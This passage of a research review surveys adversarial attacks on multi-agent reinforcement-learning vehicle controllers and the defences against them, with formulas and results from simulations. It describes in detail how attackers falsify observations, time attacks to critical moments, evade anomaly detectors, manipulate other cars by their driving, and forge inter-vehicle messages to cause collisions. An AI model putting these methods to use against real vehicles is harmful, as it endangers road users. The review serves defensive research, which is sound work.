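A MinMax variant has the highest cost in every row, but the margins vary. Against MAPPO-Lag, a safety-constrained version of MAPPO, noise had no effect, while MinMax-C caused clear violations. Against MACPO, noise did almost as much harm as MinMax-C but was less well concealed, because it reduced the reward from 526 to 497, while MinMax-C raised it to 538.

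The MinMax attacks are slightly more effective than earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues ran 24 paired comparisons between the MinMax variants and their closest predecessors. MinMax did better in all 24 at the 5% level in one-sided tests, but in seven the 95% confidence interval for the difference in cost included zero.

There is less evidence on driving. In the simulated highway-env junction, which had no traffic lights, the attacker misled one of six cars, with ε = 0.04. Choosing the target action by MinMax produced a higher safety cost than the simpler attacks. This cost measures how close pairs of nearby cars came to colliding, not how many crashed. Because only one car was attacked, the experiment also did not test the coordination between several victims that distinguishes MinMax. Speed is another obstacle, since the attack took about 0.6 seconds of computing per step in the robot-hand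 task, while many driving simulators use steps of a tenth of a second.

### What the upper bound means

Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from any such attack in a single step:

added safety cost ≤ 2m²εLc × (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

L measures how strongly a policy can react to a change in its observation, c limits how much one agent can affect the cost, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state, and γ is the discount factor. The number of attacked agents, m, is squared because each additional attacked agent changes the team's behaviour and also has its own effect on the cost. Tripling m therefore raises the limit ninefold, while tripling ε triples it.

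An upper bound limits the harm that any attack satisfying the assumptions can do, but it does not show that any attack comes close to that limit. The corresponding lower bound for one step is negative, so the bounds also allow for an attack that makes the team safer.

The measured costs grew much more slowly than the upper bound, which grows with the square of the number of victims. For WCMASAC in the robot-hand task, MinMax-C added 6.0 to the cost with one victim, 11.6 with two and 19.1 with three, roughly in proportion to the number of victims. Squared growth would have given 24 with two and 54 with three. For MACPO, the third victim added very little. A larger ε did not always make the attack more effective. With two or three victims, the attack on WCMASAC was most effective at an ε of around 0.06.

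The bound for a whole episode has an extra term that grows with m³ε², because early errors lead the team into situations it would not otherwise have met. At γ = 0.99, this term is the larger of the two once mεL exceeds about 0.005. With one victim and ε = 0.06, that happens when L is above about 0.08. Over a long drive, the bound may therefore grow almost with the cube of the number of victims and the square of the budget, which makes it a very loose guide to actual harm.

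### Attacks with less knowledge

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks* shows that an attacker can do without the policies and critics, and even without seeing the agents' actions. The attacker records what the agents observe and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. Agents in the same scene see related things, so the prediction error is normally small. The attack, called Misalign, then looks for small changes that make it as large as possible:

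maximise the average of ‖f(others' false observations) − own false observation‖², with no input changed by more than ε.

Falsified observations make cooperating vehicles disagree about their surroundings. In a merge, for example, each car might wrongly believe that the other is further back, so both go.

Recordings from 1,000 simulation steps were enough to train f, and in the earlier version's tests, larger datasets made no noticeable difference. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps would be less than two minutes of driving. In several of the 22 tasks, Misalign matched or outperformed attacks that first imitate the victims' policies and so also need recordings of their actions. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes how such an imitation-based attack can be made on single robots using only recorded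 demonstrations of the task.

A second method in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's inputs without reading the observations. The patterns are chosen to be at right angles to each other. With two inputs, the method might add (+ε, +ε) to one agent's inputs and (+ε, −ε) to the other's. In the earlier version's experiments, this sometimes beat Misalign when agents could see only their immediate surroundings, but it did little better than noise in three StarCraft combat scenarios.

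The 22 tasks cover food gathering, warehouse robots and StarCraft battles, and none involves driving. Some of the perturbation budgets are also large, such as the ε = 0.75 used to make episodes 286% longer in one gathering task. Cars would probably be more vulnerable when their observations overlap, as at a busy merge, than when they are far apart.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) focuses on choosing which agent to attack. Its attack, AdapAM, trains a policy that picks one agent at each time step and then the action that agent should take. The policy's reward is the negative of the team's reward. AdapAM then uses the gradients of surrogate models, trained to imitate the victims, to find a false observation that makes the agent take that action.

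In eight simulated tasks from StarCraft, football and simple navigation, AdapAM usually did more harm than four other attacks. In one StarCraft scenario, it cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.02 and its win rate from 100% to zero. Random changes to every agent's observations did almost as much damage, cutting the reward to 9.36, but AdapAM altered only one agent's observations at a time, and its largest change to any input was 0.14, against 0.35 for the random changes. A detector of abnormal actions was also less accurate against AdapAM, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 against the random changes. In the two scenarios with the largest teams, AdapAM did less harm than the random changes, presumably because one misled agent matters less among many.

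Chen and colleagues describe the setting as strictly black-box because the attacker cannot see the policies' parameters. However, the attacker must still record observations and actions, read the global state and the team's reward, and control the victims' actions while it trains. For road vehicles, this amounts to having a realistic copy of the system to practise on.

### When to attack

In the braking example, the attacker could change A's decision only while the true score was below 0.16. Falsifying observations on an empty road would achieve nothing and might reveal the attack.

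In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing of an attack matters against a single learned driver. Their simulated car turned left across traffic at a junction in SUMO, where the surrounding vehicles followed SUMO's driving rules. The attacker was a second learned policy, rewarded only for collisions, that decided at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to provoke. Besides the budget ε, it had a limit on the number of steps it could attack, set far below the length of the drive.

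A car trained with PPO crashed in 10% of 100 test drives without an attack. A well-timed attack on an average of 2.5 steps per drive raised this to 96%. Attacking at every step took 17 steps on average and caused crashes in 98% of drives. An attack that aimed for random actions at every step caused crashes in 46%. Across four learning algorithms, the well-timed attack led to collisions in 88% to 98% of drives. In lighter traffic, this fell to 64% to 84% because there were fewer cars to hit.

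The paper calls its attack black-box, but it creates the false observations with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, both of which need a gradient. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lists the victim's policy among the inputs to this step. The results are therefore best treated as white-box.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) takes such findings as a sign that a few critical moments account for many driving failures. This is plausible but less certain for cooperating vehicles, because a neighbour might brake in time to prevent a collision or might itself react badly. Research on jointly trained drivers with faulty observations, such as *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025), has concentrated on making those drivers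 more robust.

### Do small perturbations resemble real sensor interference?

Zhu and colleagues justify the budget ε as a model of sensor error and uncertain estimates. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) likewise allows a small change at every step and keeps each value between 0 and 1, so that the policy never receives an impossible value. These changes resemble real interference less than they seem to.

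The size of the error that ε allows depends partly on the units. If a gap of 1 in the braking example means 100 metres and a closing speed of 1 means 20 metres per second, ε = 0.1 allows errors of 10 metres and 2 metres per second. The first would be a serious sensor fault, while the second might go unnoticed. If B's braking signal were a yes or no, a shift of 0.1 would be meaningless. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* applies its budget in raw units and notes that budgets are therefore specific to each environment. An ε of 0.06 for a robot hand can't be used to judge what would be small for a car.

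MinMax, Misalign and the attack in *Less is More* limit the size of each change but do not require the false positions and speeds to be consistent from one moment to the next. When a well-timed attack begins, the reported gap could jump by 10 metres in a tenth of a second while the reported speed shows the cars getting closer. Software that tracks objects over time might reject such a reading before it reached the policy. An attacker could introduce the error gradually, but would then lose some of the advantage of attacking at only two or three moments.

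The attacks also assume that someone can alter each number separately just before the policy reads it. Shining a laser at a lidar or sticking a pattern on a sign changes the raw signal instead, and the attacker cannot easily control the positions and speeds that the perception software computes from it. An attacker inside the car's internal network would fit the assumption better than one at the roadside. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* compares its two methods to intercepting data in transit and to spoofing GPS or lidar, but does not specify how the attacker becomes able to change observations.

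In other respects the model understates what an attacker can do. *MDRC* (2026), a paper on traffic signals, includes jamming and physical damage that remove sensor data. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) explicitly excludes semantic changes, which alter the content of a scene and exceed any small ε. In the braking example, jamming that removed B's signal would change that input from 0.3 to 0, and A would not brake. A defence built for changes of up to 0.1 would offer no guarantee against such an attack.

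## Which defences work against falsified observations?

Developers can train a driving policy while an attacker interferes, penalise the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations, or correct false observations before the policy uses them. All three approaches have prevented many crashes in simulators. It is less clear how well they would work against an attacker who had studied the defence.

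### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the learning loop. At each step, the policy acts on a false observation but receives the true reward for what happens. If a car crashes because the attacker made the gap ahead look longer, the update makes the car more likely to brake the next time it observes a gap that looks that long. The attacker learns too, usually from a reward that rises as the car does worse.

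*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses an attacker that learns, because a policy trained against a fixed attack might learn to resist only that attack, although a fixed attack would need less computation. The paper also warns that unconstrained training can fit the policy too closely to false observations and make learning unstable.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* introduces CARRL, which trains a single car to turn left across traffic in SUMO against an attacker that interferes only at critical moments. The attacker can act in at most five of up to 30 steps and is rewarded only for collisions, while the car is rewarded for both speed and safety. Such rare attacks produce little training data, so CARRL stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It also limits how much a false observation can change the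 car's action probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of simulated drives that ended in a collision. SAC-Lag is a standard learner with a safety constraint, and DARRL is an earlier defence trained against continuous attacks.

| Budget ε | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.03 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
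| 0.07 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 65.2 | 38.7 |

CARRL did far better than the others up to ε = 0.05 but lost much of its protection at 0.07. In denser traffic, it completed more than half of its turns even at the largest budget. Against an attacker who could interfere at every step, it had about 27% fewer collisions than a version of itself trained on constant attacks, although it completed slightly fewer turns.

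DARRL had an 18.3% collision rate even without an attack, which the paper attributes to overfitting caused by too little normal driving in training. CARRL avoided this problem but drove more slowly than PPO, averaging 10.98 metres per second without an attack, compared with PPO's 12.97. Some of CARRL's robustness may come from its lower speed, which gives the car more time to recover from a bad decision.

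### Penalising changes in behaviour

A smoothness penalty discourages the policy from changing its action much when its observation changes only slightly. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, developed a version for teams called ERNIE. For each observation o, the training program searches for the change δ that most alters the policy's output, and then adds the size of that alteration to the quantity it is minimising:

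penalty = maximum of D(π(o + δ), π(o)) over all δ no larger than ε,

total loss = usual loss + λ × average penalty, summed over the agents.

The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts against reward. For policies that output probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

Suppose that A brakes with probability 0.9 when it receives the true observation and 0.4 when it receives a false one. With P as the true case and Q as the false one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. If the false observation lowers the probability of braking only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04. The larger shift is five times the smaller one but is penalised 15 times as heavily, so training mainly removes the policy's largest reactions to false observations.

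Bukharin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, and the action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the observation, then

change in expected total reward ≤ 2Lε / (1 − γ)².

This explains why smoothness helps, but the limit is loose. At γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, yet the formula limits the loss only to 20,000 × Lε. It guarantees a loss of at most 10 only if the attacker cannot shift the action probabilities by more than 0.0005 in total, and a policy that smooth would barely react to traffic.

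Smoothness also has a drawback. At some point a merging car must switch from going to yielding, and near that point a small difference in the gap should change its decision. Bukharin and colleagues prove that good smooth policies exist where rewards and motion change gradually, but a crash is an abrupt change. They expect most environments to be smooth in most situations, and suggest that future versions could adjust λ to the situation.

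Training can become unstable because the worst δ changes whenever the policy does. ERNIE therefore accounts for how δ will change with each policy update, which makes training a Stackelberg game. In simulations of four traffic lights, its rewards stayed steadier than an undefended learner's when observations were noisy or cars drove at unfamiliar speeds. Training with random noise worked well against similar noise but poorly when the cars' speeds changed.

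### R-CCMARL at a simulated junction

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) presents R-CCMARL, a method that combines a smoothness penalty with an estimate of collision risk. In the CARLA simulator, three cars running the same policy cross a T-junction, one going straight and two turning left. Each car receives a small camera image and five numbers, and shares what it extracts from them with the others.

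During training, the cars act only on true observations. For each one, the program also calculates a false image and adds a penalty of √(½ KL), where KL compares the action probabilities for the true and false images. R-CCMARL therefore relies more on this smoothness penalty than on practice under attack. The penalty is always at least as large as the biggest difference in any action's probability between the two images. In the braking example, the penalty is 0.52 and the probability of braking differs by 0.5.

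The risk estimate uses the times at which two cars would occupy the area where their paths cross:

risk = time both cars are in the area / time from the first car entering to the last one leaving.

If A would be there from second 2 to second 4 and B from second 3 to second 5, they overlap for one second out of three, and the risk is 1/3. A separate network learns to predict safety over the rest of the drive, and a training constraint is meant to keep that prediction above a threshold.

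The attacker uses the gradient-sign method with ε = 0.1 and 20 iterations to make a car accelerate and steer the wrong way. The published formula changes each pixel by up to ε in every iteration and has no clipping step, so the total change may have exceeded 0.1. Wang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per condition, and the table shows the proportion of episodes in which cars 1, 2 and 3 reached their destinations. The "risk only" version estimates risk but leaves out the robustness constraints and training on false images.

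| Cars attacked | MAPPO | Risk only | R-CCMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, 0.66, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.92, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.94, 1.00 |
| Car 1 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.88, 0.70, 0.82 | 0.98, 0.92, 0.94 |
| Car 2 | 0.80, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.24, 0.78 | 0.98, 0.82, 0.90 |
| Car 3 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.60, 0.74 | 0.96, 0.88, 0.88 |
| All three | 0.40, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.78, 0.08, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.78, 0.84 |

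Under MAPPO, errors spread between cars. Attacking only car 3 cut car 2's success rate from 0.66 to 0.10. R-CCMARL prevented most of this damage, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. Estimating risk accounted for much of the gain for cars 1 and 3, but car 2 needed the full method. With all three cars under attack, the risk-only version kept the success rates of cars 1 and 3 at 0.78 and 0.70.

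A second scene added seven cars on CARLA's autopilot at a four-way junction. Wang and colleagues used it to compare R-CCMARL with ERNIE's training method, which they applied to their own network. Without an attack, the success rates were similar: 0.80, 0.76 and 0.80 for R-CCMARL, and 0.81, 0.74 and 0.68 for ERNIE. With all three cars under attack, R-CCMARL's rates fell to 0.56, 0.58 and 0.42, and ERNIE's fell to 0.30, 0.18 and 0.24. The gaps were smaller when only one car was under attack, and with 50 episodes some could be due to chance. The tables also seem to contain errors. A success rate of 0.81 is impossible in 50 episodes, and one set of risk figures is identical to a set from the first scene.

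The attacker never changed the five numeric inputs (the car's throttle, speed, steering, distance from the centre of the road and angle to the road). Wang and colleagues argue that this did not distort the comparison, because MAPPO had the same inputs and still failed, but MAPPO's failure shows only that accurate numbers are not enough to protect a car. R-CCMARL's penalty encourages its policy to rely on inputs the attacker leaves unchanged, so falsifying the speed reading as well might do considerably more harm.

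### Reconstructing the observation from the past

OFT-MARL, the method that Shi and colleagues developed for merging vehicles, uses inconsistencies over time to find and correct false observations.

At each step, a gated recurrent unit, which is a neural network with a memory, combines the new observation with a summary of earlier ones. For each neighbouring car, it outputs the probability that the data are false and an estimate of the car's true position and speed. The driving policy receives the raw observation, the probabilities and the estimates, and learns how much weight to give each. In a simulator the true values are known, so the training program can correct the recurrent network directly.

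OFT-MARL also uses adversarial training. A second learner chooses the size of the observation errors, while the car that receives them and the neighbour they concern are picked at random. The errors affect only the neighbours' relative positions and speeds, not the car's information about itself.

Shi and colleagues tested four cars at a merge in a modified version of highway-env. With the attacker active in both training and testing, OFT-MARL had collisions in 12.5% of episodes, compared with 22.9% for undefended MADDPG. MADDPG trained and tested without faults had collisions in 11.3%. OFT-MARL without its memory network had collisions in 15.1%, so about three-quarters of the improvement over undefended MADDPG came from other changes to training, which included giving the critics the true state of the road.

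The memory network found 95.8% of the faults and raised 37 false alarms in almost 60,000 normal cases. It reduced the mean position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres and the mean speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 metres per second. However, the published averages imply that most of the position errors were close to 9 metres, or about two car lengths, so the detection rate is weak evidence of how well the network finds smaller errors. In one example, the position error grew by a metre per step, and the network did not detect the fault until the error reached 4 metres.

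Other methods leave the driving policy unchanged. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector trained to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If the detector's output differs too much from the latest observation, a second network replaces that observation with an estimate of the true one. On simulated robots, this worked about as well as adversarial training and did not reduce performance without an attack.

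Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, looked for unusual activity inside the policy network of a single car in highway-env. Most of their 11 detectors separated attacked from normal driving almost perfectly at the largest perturbation. To measure the effect on crashes, they accepted a false-alarm rate of 10% and assumed that the car stopped safely in the emergency lane at the first alarm. If false alarms were independent, the car would have a 98% chance of stopping needlessly within 40 decisions. False alarms probably come in clusters, which would lower that figure, but needless stops would still be a serious drawback.

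### Why reward fell while collisions barely changed

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained policies with random errors, froze them, and trained a new attacker against each one. OFT-MARL's average reward fell from −0.14 under random errors to −5.72 under the trained attacker, but its collision rate rose only from 12.9% to 13.3%. For undefended MADDPG, the average reward fell from −1.26 to −4.91, and the collision rate fell from 21.2% to 18.4%.

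The attacker aimed to lower the cars' total reward, which fell with delays as well as collisions. In one recorded case, the attacker made car 2 appear further ahead and faster than it was, so car 4 left too little room and the two collided. In another, the attacker made car 2 appear further back and slower than it was. Car 4 braked needlessly, cars 1 and 3 braked in turn, and the merge took longer. Needless braking lowers the reward without causing a crash, and it can even prevent a crash.

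The steady collision rate is weak evidence of safety because this attacker had no particular incentive to cause crashes. An attacker like CARRL's, which earns reward only for collisions, would be a better test.

### How demanding were the tests?

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* points out that attacking a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Anyone who can practise on a copy of the policy can train a new attacker for it. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show that an attacker can find the best attack efficiently, but finding the best defence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also identify many cases in which finding the best defence is feasible.

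To test a defence convincingly, researchers would therefore need to train a new attacker against the finished policy, including any detector, and then vary the number of vehicles and the attacker's budget. Published tests do only part of this.

| Defence | Did the attacker know the defence? | More vehicles? | Larger budget? | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CCMARL | It used the policy's gradients, but with the same goal as in training | Seven autopilot cars, but still three learners | No | No loss of success compared with MAPPO |
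| OFT-MARL | A new attacker practised against the finished policy, aiming to lower reward | No | No | Merges took about 1% longer |
| CARRL | It used the policy's gradients and aimed for collisions | Denser traffic, but one learner | Yes, up to 0.07 | About 15% slower than PPO |
| Detector by Pintor and colleagues | No | No | Several sizes | False alarms in 10% of normal cases |

Shi and colleagues tested OFT-MARL against the most independent attacker, which was newly trained. It raised the collision rate of the best of six trained policies from 2.4% without faults to 10.1%. The researchers describe the loss of performance as marginal, but the collision rate quadrupled. The undefended policy did much worse, at 21.6%. Random errors raised OFT-MARL's rate to 10.4%, which again suggests that the attacker was concentrating on delays.

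The defence in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* also depends on the budget during training, because it assumes that the learner knows ε or an upper limit on it. A manufacturer would have to guess this limit, and the CARRL results show that protection can fade quickly if the guess is too low.

### What a certified defence can prove

A certified defence offers a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has tried. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for teams. At each step, the program adds random noise to the agents' observations 10,000 times, records the actions that the policy chooses, and has each agent take its most common one. A small falsification can only slightly change how often each action comes up, so a clear winner stays the winner.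 The action is certain not to change for any falsification up to the radius

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winner's share, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.128.

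The radius limits the combined change to all of an agent's inputs, measured as a straight-line distance. CARRL's car has 26 inputs, and the smallest attack in the CARRL experiments, a shift of 0.03 in each, gives a distance of 0.03 × √26 = 0.153. The certificate in the example would not cover this attack.

The radius for a team is that of its least robust agent. The estimates p₁ and p₂ come from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1% per agent, a four-agent team has up to a 4% chance of at least one error at every step. Mu and colleagues control this with a statistical correction that accounts for each agent's importance to the team. The certificate excludes agents that fail the test, so it may not cover every car. A second method follows the alternative actions that uncertified agents might take and calculates the lowest reward the team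 could receive.

In simple games with two and four agents, the certified radii were between 0.012 and 0.038, apart from one value of 0.284 that may be a misprint. Changing every colour value in one of R-CCMARL's camera images by 0.1 gives a distance of about 20, roughly 500 times 0.038. The defence also requires a lot of computation, because a car making ten decisions per second would have to evaluate its policy 100,000 times per second.

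Even with a large certified radius, the car would be guaranteed only to act as it would have without the attack. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the cars trained without faults collided in 11.3% of merges even without interference, and a certificate would also cover the actions that led to those collisions.

Certificates of this kind also do not apply to attacks that replace the content of a scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that many defences look strong because small pixel changes rarely alter what an image shows. Their attack generates realistic images that fit what the agent has already observed but leave out, for example, a pedestrian on a crossing. It cut the rewards of single agents by more than half and defeated every defence they tested, including methods that reconstruct observations from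 earlier ones. Checking for consistency over time cannot expose a false image designed to be consistent. A nearby car with its own view of the crossing might still report the pedestrian, unless the attacker has also falsified that car's observations or messages.

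## What can an attacker do with one vehicle or its messages?

An attacker can drive its own car in a way that leads cooperating vehicles to make bad decisions, even though their observations are accurate.

Suppose car A is on the ramp, car B is on the through lane, and the attacker's car M is just ahead of B. M slows a little, so B brakes. A's policy has learned that a through-lane car that brakes near the ramp is making room, so A begins to merge. M then speeds up, B follows, and A and B head for the same gap and crash. Every position and speed that A and B observed was correct, and M is not involved in the crash. A human driver could fall for this too, but an attacker with a copy of A's policy can practise in a simulator to find when the trick works best.

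The attacker needs no access to anyone's software, but it can only do what a car can do, and the other cars can see it. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* trains several attacking cars together. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned adversarial driver in highway-env and leaves the multi-agent case to future work.

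### Adversarial minority influence

A hostile car among several cooperating ones faces two difficulties: it is hard to tell which changes the attacker caused, because all the cars influence each other, and a change in one car's behaviour may do no harm, because the others adapt. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025) addresses both with a method called AMI. The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means a small group swaying a large one.

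A natural measure of influence is mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces the uncertainty about another's next action:

mutual information = H(victim's next action) − H(victim's next action, given the attacker's action).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms take the current state and the victims' current actions as known. Because the victims' policies are fixed while the attacker is still learning, the attacker can most easily raise the mutual information by making its own actions good predictors of what the victims will do anyway. A car that brakes whenever nearby traffic is about to brake would score well without influencing anyone. Li and colleagues drop the second term for this reason. In their tests, attackers rewarded for mutual information often did worse than attackers with no influence reward at all.

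The first term alone rewards the attacker for making victims unpredictable, which is not necessarily harmful. AMI therefore replaces it with a target action for each victim. When there is a fixed list of actions, the score for one victim is

influence = −Σ |p(action) − target(action)|,

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions, and the target is 1 for the desired action and 0 for the rest. A separate network predicts p, the victim's next action probabilities, averaged over what the attacker might do. Suppose the target for A is braking, and A would accelerate, hold speed or brake with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score is −(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8) = −1.6. If M's driving shifts the probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score rises to −0.8. The attacker's reward at each step is its ordinary reward for harming the team plus λ times the total influence on all victims, so with λ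 = 0.1 this shift earns it an extra 0.08.

A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", sees the full state and sets a target action for every victim at every step. It earns the same reward for harm as the attacker, and learns by trial and error which combinations of actions are bad for the team as a whole. At a merge, for example, getting car A to go is harmless if car B yields, so the oracle would have to learn to push both cars towards going. The oracle is needed only in training, and afterwards the attacker acts on its own local observations.

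Li and colleagues call AMI a black-box attack because the attacker never sees the victims' parameters or rewards, cannot alter their observations and cannot choose which agent it controls. But the attacker needs a simulator where it can observe the full state and train against the victims' policies.

The team tested AMI on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place, with one robot under the attacker's control. The attacker trained in simulation and earned reward for keeping the robots apart. In ten physical trials per method, AMI scored significantly better than each of the older attacks. In the photographed outcome, however, the attacker lured only one robot away to join it, while the others still gathered. Under the older attacks, all the victims gathered.

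AMI did the most harm in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the 12 were StarCraft battles, and the other six involved controlling jointed robots. In one battle, the attacker's movements split its own side into two groups that reached the enemy at different times and failed to concentrate their fire. None of the tasks involved driving, and the results may not carry over to traffic because cars can often avoid harm by slowing down, whereas StarCraft units have to coordinate closely to win.

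### An early driving test and its retraining defence

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, tested adversarial vehicles at a T-junction in CARLA. Their framework, MAD-ARL, has two victim cars that steer from small camera images and do not communicate. The victims trained together with PPO for 610 episodes. The researchers then froze the victims' policies and trained an adversarial car against one victim for 101 episodes.

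The researchers made two versions of the adversary. Both earned reward for speed and for progress towards a destination, plus a small reward for leaving their lane or the road. One version also earned a large reward for collisions. As a defence, the researchers retrained the victims for 306 episodes with the adversary present.

The table gives the average error rates for victims 1 and 2 over 50 test episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measure errors within an episode, not the proportion of episodes with a crash.

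| Situation | Collisions with cars | Off-road driving |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.09, 0.28 |
| Collision-seeking adversary | 0.19, 0.10 | 0.16, 0.38 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.26, 0.39 | 0.04, 0.21 |
| Off-road adversary | 0.55, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.97 |
| The same, after retraining | 0.08, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.17 |

The adversary with no reward for crashing caused the most collisions. It drove in ways the victims had never seen, and they hit each other as well as the adversary. The gap between it and the collision-seeking adversary may be partly an artefact, because episodes with the collision-seeking car stopped early after a crash, which left fewer later errors to count.

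Retraining against the off-road adversary cut collisions sharply, but retraining against the collision-seeking one made them more frequent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the victims could rarely recover from deliberate collisions and so learned little about avoiding them. The successful retraining improved what the cars did after their first collision but barely delayed that collision, which still came after about 15 seconds.

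It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the adversary. Retraining gave the victims about 45% more driving experience, and their off-road errors fell below the level they had shown with no adversary present. More ordinary training might have achieved some of this, but the experiment had no comparison group to test that. The researchers also did not train a new adversary against the retrained cars.

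### False messages

When cars exchange information, an attacker can also intercept and alter a message, or take over a car and send false messages from it. Encryption prevents only the first of these attacks. The compromised car's driving may look normal throughout, which makes the car hard to identify.

In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that share the internal outputs of their neural networks. They found that one false message, indistinguishable from a normal one, could severely degrade performance, but it did less damage as the number of honest agents grew.

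An attacker that can alter only a few messages has to choose them well. The 2026 study by Standen and colleagues makes this choice from gradients. For each message a car receives, the attacker adds up the absolute values of the gradient entries that belong to it:

influence of message j = Σ |∂L/∂mⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the numbers in the message and L is the attacker's objective. If B's message to A has entries of 0.5 and −0.3, its influence is 0.8. If C's has entries of 0.1 and 0.2, its influence is 0.3, so the attacker alters B's message. The victim is the car whose most influential messages have the largest total, and the attacker strikes when that total exceeds a threshold.

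Standen and colleagues also changed the attack's objective. A standard attack makes the victim take any action other than the one it intended, which may be harmless if another action is nearly as good. Their "maximum" objective aims for the action the victim rates worst. Their "weighted" objective favours each action in proportion to how much worse the victim rates it, which may be easier to achieve.

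Their test closest to driving was TrafficJunction, a grid game in which cars on crossing routes can only stop or go. The small version has up to five cars and one junction, and the large one has up to 20 cars and four junctions. The table shows the average number of collisions per episode when the cars share their full observations. The older rule attacks when the victim's best and worst actions differ most in estimated value, and picks messages at random.

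| Version | Steps attacked | No attack | Weighted | Maximum | Older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 25% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Small | about 75% | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| Large | about 25% | 0.14 | 13.55 | 11.94 | 8.08 |
| Large | about 50% | 0.14 | 17.29 | 18.03 | 15.23 |
| Large | about 75% | 0.14 | 15.29 | 14.06 | 22.00 |

In the large version, two other timing rules changed the victim's action at every attacked step, yet collisions stayed at 0.22 or below. The attacks evidently came at steps when it hardly mattered whether the victim stopped or went.

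The choice of message mattered less than the choice of objective. With about a quarter of steps under attack in the large version, the weighted objective lowered the reward from −28 to −170 with selected messages and to −164 with random ones. The standard objective lowered it only to −31. Because there are only two actions, all three objectives push the victim towards the same alternative, so the difference presumably came from which victims and moments each objective led the attacker to target.

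The new methods also failed in several settings. In the large version, they were less effective than the older rule once the attacker struck in about 75% of steps. They had almost no effect on TrafficJunction cars that used a learned code of four possible messages. Collisions there were 0.16 without an attack and stayed between 0.11 and 0.19 under the new methods, while an older rule raised them to 0.67. In a navigation game, light attacks improved the team's reward from 1.56 to about 1.98, which means the victims' own choices had not been the best ones.

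All of these attacks were white-box and the victims had no defences. As a simple defence, Standen and colleagues suggest that cars with a fixed set of messages replace anything they receive with the nearest valid message. That would remove small changes, but an attacker could still substitute one valid message for another.

### Colluding vehicles and learned traffic signals

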